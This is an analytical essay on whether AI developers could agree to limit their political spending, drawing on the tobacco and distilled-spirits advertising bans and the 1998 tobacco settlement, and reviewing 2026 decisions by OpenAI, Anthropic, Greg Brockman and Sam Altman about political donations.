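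Advertising budgets recovered, but competition seems to have weakened. Eckard (1991), in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, treated the ban as a natural experiment. Banning the most effective kind of advertising should make an industry more competitive if advertising mainly protects established brands, and less competitive if it mainly helps challengers. Eckard compared several measures of competition before and after 1971 and found that competition fell and profits rose significantly.

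Studies of share prices disagree. Mark Mitchell and Harold Mulherin (1988) compared cigarette companies' shares with the market when news made a ban more likely, and concluded that investors expected the companies to gain. Lamdin (1999), in *Event Studies of Regulation and New Results*, examined the same question and found no such gain. This method works best when a law surprises investors, but the ban took shape over about a year of hearings and votes. Eckard's evidence on profits is more direct, although other changes in the 1970s could also have raised profits.

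Quebec banned advertising aimed at children, and *Advertising Restrictions and Competition in the Children's Breakfast Cereal Industry* found that older, better-known cereals gained market share there at the expense of newer ones. Limits on influence spending might also favour established companies. Google and Microsoft have had large Washington offices for much longer than Anthropic has, and an equal cap would let them keep the contacts they had already paid for.

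The ban had little effect on smoking. James Hamilton found in 1972 that it had not significantly reduced total demand for cigarettes, and Johnson (1988), in *Cigarette Advertising and Public Policy*, describes later work that reached much the same conclusion. One would expect this if the companies' commercials had mostly offset one another.

### The anti-smoking messages

Stations had to broadcast free anti-smoking messages only because they carried cigarette commercials. When the commercials ended, most of the messages did too. Annual consumption fell from about 4,280 cigarettes per adult in 1967 to 3,985 in 1970, while the messages were on the air, then rose to about 4,150 by 1973.

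Hamilton estimated that the messages had reduced smoking several times as much as the companies' own advertising had increased it. Doron, a political scientist writing in 1979, called the ban one of the neater examples of an industry using regulation for its own purposes. The timing of the recovery doesn't prove that the end of the messages caused it, but the industry clearly cared about such messages. The National Cancer Institute (2020) describes how the industry later worked, sometimes through intermediaries, to stop or weaken anti-smoking campaigns.

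An agreement among AI developers could silence critics in a similar way. If Anthropic stopped funding Public First Action in return for silence from Leading the Future, the public would hear fewer arguments both for and against regulation.

### The 1998 Master Settlement Agreement

In the 1990s most American states sued the cigarette companies to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. The companies first sought a national settlement through an act of Congress, including an antitrust exemption that would cover joint limits on marketing. In March 1998 Robert Pitofsky, the FTC's chairman, presented the *Prepared Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (1998) to a Senate committee. According to the FTC's summary, the commission believed that the industry "has not established a need for any antitrust exemption". Pitofsky asked whether each company could comply on its own. The bill failed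 that summer.

In November the four largest companies settled with 46 states instead. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to give up billboards, advertisements on public transport, cartoon characters and clothing with brand names. They also agreed to close the Tobacco Institute, the trade association that had lobbied for them and announced the 1964 code.

The agreement also limits lobbying, which makes it unusually relevant to AI developers. The companies may not oppose, directly or through others, state or local bills on a fixed list of measures against youth smoking, such as restrictions on cigarette vending machines. They may not support federal laws that would override the states' rights under the settlement. Their lobbyists must certify in writing that they will follow these terms. The companies can still oppose tobacco taxes, or any bill that combines a listed measure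 with something else.

These terms would be a useful model for a pact limited to contested issues. They list particular kinds of bill, so nobody needs to divide a lobbying budget by subject. But the companies can oppose a listed bill if a legislator adds an unrelated clause to it, and an AI pact with the same exception would have the same loophole.

#### Enforcement

State attorneys general enforce the settlement through the courts that approved it. In 2002 a California judge fined Reynolds $20 million for placing advertisements in magazines with many teenage readers, and the company later settled for somewhat less. Attorneys general also have a reason to act that rival companies lack, because they can win votes by going to court, whereas a company that catches a competitor cheating may prefer to cheat as well.

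The states also passed laws requiring any company that refused to sign the settlement to put money aside for each pack it sold, so that staying out did not give it a large price advantage. AI developers could not impose a similar cost on Andreessen or Horowitz, and the Supreme Court's campaign finance rulings would probably prevent a state from doing so.

The marketing limits did not reduce total spending. *Reported awareness of tobacco advertising and promotion in China* gives US figures as background. Tobacco advertising rose by 22.3 percent to $8.24 billion in 1999, the year after the settlement. Spending on newspaper advertising rose by 73 percent and on direct mail by 63.8 percent. Cigarette companies alone spent $14.15 billion in 2004, although by then most of it went on discounts that lowered the price of a pack.

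Tobacco companies' spending on federal lobbying fell by more than half after 1998, according to OpenSecrets. The settlement probably caused little of the drop, since its lobbying limits apply mainly to state and local bills. The companies had spent heavily in 1998 to influence a bill in Congress, and they no longer had to once it failed.

#### Antitrust suits

Cigarette wholesalers argued that the settlement worked like a cartel. A company that gained sales had to pay the states more, and companies outside the settlement had to put money aside, so the largest companies could all raise prices without losing many customers. They raised prices by 45 cents a pack as the deal took effect.

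In *A.D. Bedell v. Philip Morris* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that the wholesalers had described an antitrust violation but ruled against them because the Noerr-Pennington protection for joint lobbying also covered the companies' negotiations with the states. In 2004 another appeals court allowed a similar challenge to New York's part of the arrangement to go forward, but the cigarette importers who brought it lost in 2010.

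Under the *Bedell* ruling, a spending pact might be legally protected if state attorneys general negotiated the terms and signed them. Developers that promised restraint only to each other would have a weak claim to this protection. The states would also need something to bargain with. The cigarette companies signed because they faced dozens of lawsuits that could have bankrupted them.

### The distillers' ban on broadcast advertising

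American distillers kept spirits advertising off the radio for 60 years, starting in 1936, and off television from 1948. Their trade association wrote the bans into its voluntary code, which did not provide for fines.

Prohibition had ended only in 1933. Many Americans still wanted to restrict alcohol, and members of Congress were proposing to ban broadcast liquor advertising. Distillers had good reason to think that whisky commercials heard at home would bring back harsher laws. A breach of the agreement would also have been obvious, since anyone with a radio could have heard it.

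Broadcasters reinforced the ban. The National Association of Broadcasters' code told stations to refuse advertisements for hard liquor, and the national networks had the same policy, so a distiller that wanted to break the ban had to find a station willing to run its advertisements. The broadcasters abandoned their code in the early 1980s, after the Justice Department brought an antitrust case against the code's limits on commercials, but the networks kept refusing liquor advertisements.

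The ban did not cover everything distillers sold. Seagram, one of the largest, advertised its wine coolers on television in the 1980s. Distillers also spent heavily on magazines and billboards.

#### How the ban ended

Brewers and winemakers had never agreed to stay off radio and television. By the mid-1990s brewers were spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on television. Americans were buying over a quarter less spirits than in 1980, and distillers increasingly blamed the ban. They argued that a standard serving of beer, wine or spirits contains the same amount of alcohol, so there was no reason to treat them differently.

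In June 1996 Seagram advertised its Crown Royal whisky on a television station in Corpus Christi, Texas. The other distillers did not punish Seagram, and in November their association dropped its voluntary ban on broadcast advertising. President Clinton criticised the decision, and the FCC's chairman wanted an inquiry, but the commission split evenly and took no action.

The national television networks kept refusing spirits advertisements after the distillers ended their own promise not to broadcast them. NBC announced in December 2001 that it would accept them but reversed its decision three months later, after protests from members of Congress and doctors' groups. Distillers bought time on cable channels and local stations instead. Spirits later gained market share from beer, but television advertising may not have contributed much, because fashions in drinking also changed.

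Seagram left the agreement because it no longer served the distillers as a group. They were losing customers to companies outside it, and the threat of new laws had faded since the 1930s. OpenAI and Anthropic would face the same problem much sooner if they limited their spending while Meta and Leading the Future's donors did not. The distillers could tolerate the brewers' advertising for decades because beer and whisky compete only partly for the same customers, whereas the two sides of a vote on preemption compete over a single result.

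### Differences between advertising and influence spending

If Reynolds lost market share because it kept a promise to limit advertising, it could advertise more the next year and win some of that share back. A developer that stayed out of the debate while Congress passed a preemption law might have to operate under that law for decades. Restraint is therefore riskier in politics than in advertising, even when the same amount of money is at stake.

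Regulators could also threaten advertisers more credibly than they can threaten political donors. Cigarette makers offered to leave television when a ban was already likely, and in 1972 the Supreme Court let the ban stand. At the time, the Court gave commercial advertising little protection. Because it now strongly protects political spending, AI donors have no comparable reason to limit themselves before Congress does.

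Broadcasters could still refuse the advertisements, as they did with spirits. Federal law requires stations to sell time to candidates for federal office, but not to super PACs. If the main stations in a district refused advertisements from both AI super PAC networks, neither network would need to trust the other. Each station would have to decide for itself, since a joint refusal would raise its own antitrust questions, and would have to turn down customers that pay more for airtime than candidates do. The networks could then move their money to streaming services, online advertising and mail, as the cigarette companies moved theirs to magazines and billboards in 1971.

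## What AI developers did in 2026 to limit their own spending

The AI companies and executives who held back political money in 2026 mostly decided to do so alone, whereas cigarette makers and distillers limited their advertising together. In the one known case where two rivals agreed not to fight, OpenAI made the agreement with an advocacy group, not another developer.

### The ballot deal in California

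In late 2025, two proposals on children and AI were heading for California's November 2026 ballot. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews films and apps for families, had filed one, and OpenAI then filed its own. When California voters approve two conflicting measures, the one with more votes prevails, so each sponsor would have needed a majority and more votes than the other. In a similar contest in 2022, Native American tribes and online betting companies backed rival California measures on sports betting. The campaigns cost more than $400 million in total, and voters rejected both measures.

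In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media replaced their separate proposals with a joint one that would have made AI companies estimate their users' ages, give parents more control and accept independent audits. OpenAI reportedly pledged $10 million to the campaign for it. The two groups later seem to have dropped the signature drive and taken the idea to the state legislature.

The deal removed the two sides' reason to outspend each other, though it didn't cap anyone's spending. Suppose each had valued its own measure at $100 million. In the lottery contest, each would have spent $25 million and netted $25 million on average. If OpenAI paid the whole $10 million for a joint measure that was sure to pass, it would do better than in the contest if the joint text was worth more than $35 million to it. So a company can give up much of what it wants and still gain from a compromise.

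This kind of deal is also easier to keep than a spending cap. Ballot filings are public, so each side could see whether the other had withdrawn its measure. A California initiative needed about 546,000 valid signatures by early summer, so a sponsor that went back on the deal in May would have had almost no time to collect them. A compromise in a legislature has no such protection, because either side can return to its own version whenever the bill is open for amendment.

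OpenAI and Anthropic could have tried the same thing with their competing bills in Illinois. The antitrust risk would probably have been low, since they would have been lobbying for a joint bill. But they would have had to agree on when a developer is liable for a disaster, which is much harder than agreeing to spend less.

### OpenAI's statement

In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (June 1, 2026), OpenAI wrote that it had not given to any super PAC, candidate or campaign and had no employee-funded political action committee. It promised to be transparent if that changed. It also wrote that Greg Brockman supported the Leading the Future network in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI neither directed the network nor had "visibility into their operations".

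The company gave up less than it might appear, because federal law already bars companies from giving to federal candidates. The main choice it described was staying out of super PACs, and it did not mention gifts to advocacy nonprofits, ballot campaigns or trade associations. It described what it had done so far and made no commitment about the future except to tell the public about its gifts. It didn't promise to do so before giving the money, and a rival that learned of a gift only afterwards would have lost time to respond.

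Gizmodo, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, took part in early conversations about founding Leading the Future. OpenAI may still have no say in the network now, but the report makes the separation look less complete. Campaign Legal Center wrote in September that AI developers "like OpenAI and Anthropic", along with several executives and investors, had given more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and nonprofits. If OpenAI was among the donors, it may have given to a nonprofit, which its June statement did not rule out, or given after June without announcing it. Campaign Legal Center's wording may also be imprecise, since other sources attribute the large gifts connected to OpenAI to the Brockmans.

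### What Altman said in June

Sam Altman met Senator Bernie Sanders in Washington two days after the statement. Altman told reporters afterwards that he did not plan to donate in the midterms, according to *OpenAI首席执行官称自己不打算为2026年美国中期选举捐* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese financial news service Sina Finance (新浪财经). He said he sympathised with people who did plan to give, because opposition to the industry was growing. He also said nobody could hold OpenAI to a different standard from its competitors, and if those competitors pooled their money against OpenAI, it had to be able to hit back. But he wanted the rules changed for everyone and money out of politics.

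This is close to the reasoning behind a spending pact. Altman would rather that nobody spent, but he would not promise to hold back while others were free to attack. He left out the details that would make this an offer, such as what he would count as an attack or what OpenAI would do if Anthropic cut its giving. At the meeting, Sanders had also objected to the industry's election spending. His spokesman said that Altman "did not commit" on any of the senator's main points (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026, *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting*).

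He gave up little with his personal decision. Gizmodo found that his largest political contributions in 2025 were $7,000 to a fund supporting Senator Mark Warner and $6,600 to Virginia's Democratic Party. He has occasionally given more, including $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

### Brockman's second gift

Greg and Anna Brockman held back more money than anyone else. Leading the Future had said that the couple would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026, and in February 2026 it told *The New York Times* to expect the second $25 million by the end of March. The money did not arrive in the first half of the year. About ten days after OpenAI's statement, Brockman told staff in a Slack message that he and his wife "have no plans to donate more at this time". The message became public only on September 30, when the *Times* reported it, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of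 a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

If Leading the Future counted the promised gift as money raised, the missing gift could account for more than half of the roughly $40 million gap between the total it announced in April and what it can be shown to have spent or kept. The network probably would have run few additional advertisements in 2026 with the gift, because it finished the elections with just over $20 million unspent, although it might have planned a bigger campaign if it had expected more money. The effect on 2028 could be larger, because with the gift the network would be starting with about $45 million.

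Brockman's decision also shows how restraint kept private can fail to prompt a rival to hold back too. In July, readers of Leading the Future's filings could see that the second gift was missing, but not whether it was late or cancelled. Anthropic had not heard about the decision when it confirmed its own second gift to Public First Action on July 21, ten weeks before the *Times* story. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have held back if Brockman had announced his decision in June, and the company had its own reasons for giving.

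The Brockmans have not left politics. Tech Policy Press notes that they also gave $25 million to President Trump's super PAC.

### Anthropic's conditions

Anthropic made both of its $20 million gifts to Public First Action on the condition that the nonprofit not use the money to influence elections. The condition probably had little effect on what the network spent on elections.

By June, Public First Action's own figures implied that it had raised at least $60 million from donors other than Anthropic, while its super PACs reported receiving only $24.3 million from it. Unless those donors set similar conditions, the nonprofit could have paid for its election work twice over without using Anthropic's money.

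Anthropic's gifts may have made room for Public First Action to spend more on elections, despite the condition Anthropic placed on them. Lawyers commonly read the limit on an advocacy nonprofit's political spending as just under half of its total spending. With $60 million from other donors and nothing from Anthropic, the group could spend just under $30 million on elections. If Anthropic adds $40 million for research, lobbying and public education, that limit rises to just under $50 million. There is no evidence that the group has come close to either figure, and Anthropic may well have set the condition because it wanted the money to go to public education.

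Outsiders cannot check whether the nonprofit keeps to the condition because its payments are private. In practice, the nonprofit and Anthropic would have to resolve any breach themselves.

In other ways Anthropic moved further into election politics in 2026. In April it registered an employee-funded political action committee, which OpenAI said it did not have. Such a committee can take at most $5,000 a year from each employee, so it will stay small compared with the super PACs. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to Public First's bipartisan super PAC. His gift could pay for the election advertising that the company's condition rules out.

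The table compares these decisions on the points that matter for a pact.

| Step | Is it binding? | Can outsiders check it? | Does it depend on a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Common Sense Media's joint ballot measure | Partly, because of the signature deadline | Yes | Yes, each dropped its own measure |
| Anthropic's condition on its gifts | On the nonprofit, if Anthropic enforces it | No | No |
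| OpenAI's absence from super PACs | No | Yes, for direct gifts; no, for gifts through nonprofits | Yes, judging by Altman's remarks in June |
| Altman's plan not to give to the midterms | No | Yes, for gifts to candidates and super PACs | Not stated |
| Brockman's dropped gift | No | Yes, from Leading the Future's filings | No |

### Why they held back

Pressure from OpenAI's staff is the best-documented reason for Brockman's decision. In his message he said he felt "terrible" that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here". Employees had criticised the first gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. In July, according to Stan, some of them promised a joint gift of over $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns for stronger AI rules. The pledge came too late to have influenced Brockman's decision, announced in June, but it suggests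 how strongly some of his colleagues felt. The Guardrails Alliance credited the decision to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, though it had an interest in doing so.

Poor results explain less, because Brockman wrote to staff nearly two weeks before the New York primary and months before November. He may have disliked how the network was using his money, since he had said in May that he didn't agree with all of its spending decisions. Results could have influenced what people said later. In a Politico article that Encode republished as *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that Leading the Future went into the Bores race as "a genuinely frightening force" and that politicians no longer feared it afterward. If donors agree with him, they have less reason to give again.

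Public hostility to AI probably mattered too, but it can lead donors to spend either more or less. In June, Altman said it was why he understood people who wanted to spend. By October, he thought spending could not fix it. Dayen argued in *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* (2026) that even the industry's richest donors were holding back because their money might hurt the candidates they supported.

A stock market listing is another possible reason, since a company preparing to sell shares would rather not have its president paying for attack advertisements. But no one involved has given this as a reason, and Anthropic doubled its giving in July while also moving towards a listing. Saving money is an even weaker explanation. The Brockmans' gifts are not company money, and Fortune cites an estimate that OpenAI lost $38.5 billion in 2025, more than 1,500 times the gift that Brockman dropped.

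OpenAI's change of policy may be the most important reason for its distance from Leading the Future. Its lobbyists had increasingly followed Anthropic in supporting new safety rules, according to ИноСМИ's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), a Russian translation of Politico's October interview with Altman. A network fighting strict rules had become an embarrassment to a company asking for some of them. The two developers still disagree on much. In the same interview, Altman rejected the view that AI is so dangerous that one lab should control it, calling this "a completely unacceptable trade-off", according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's proposed rules would apply only to the most advanced models.

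### What Altman said in October

In that interview, Altman said the industry's midterm spending was clearly not working. He did not think money in politics would improve people's view of AI. He thought the industry should deal with the problems that worried people, and that many in the industry did not seem to understand those problems.

Altman's reasoning had changed since June, when he argued that rivals' money was dangerous enough that OpenAI must be able to hit back. If that is right, OpenAI needs some assurance from its rivals before it can safely stay out. If the money does nothing, OpenAI can stay out whatever they do and would gain nothing by bargaining for their restraint. Altman may believe both, since money can fail to make the public like AI and still help defeat one candidate in a primary. But he would only have a reason to negotiate over spending he thinks works, and he hasn't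 said which kind does.

When Amodei called on the industry in September to slow the pace of AI development, Altman backed him the same day and said OpenAI would give outside testers the same access as its staff, according to The Next Web. In his reported remarks on political money, Altman offered no comparable step that a rival could match.

The restraint also did not cover lobbying or the network's other donors. Stan reports that Leading the Future still spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. OpenAI and Anthropic both kept increasing their registered lobbying, where a rival could most easily verify a cut.
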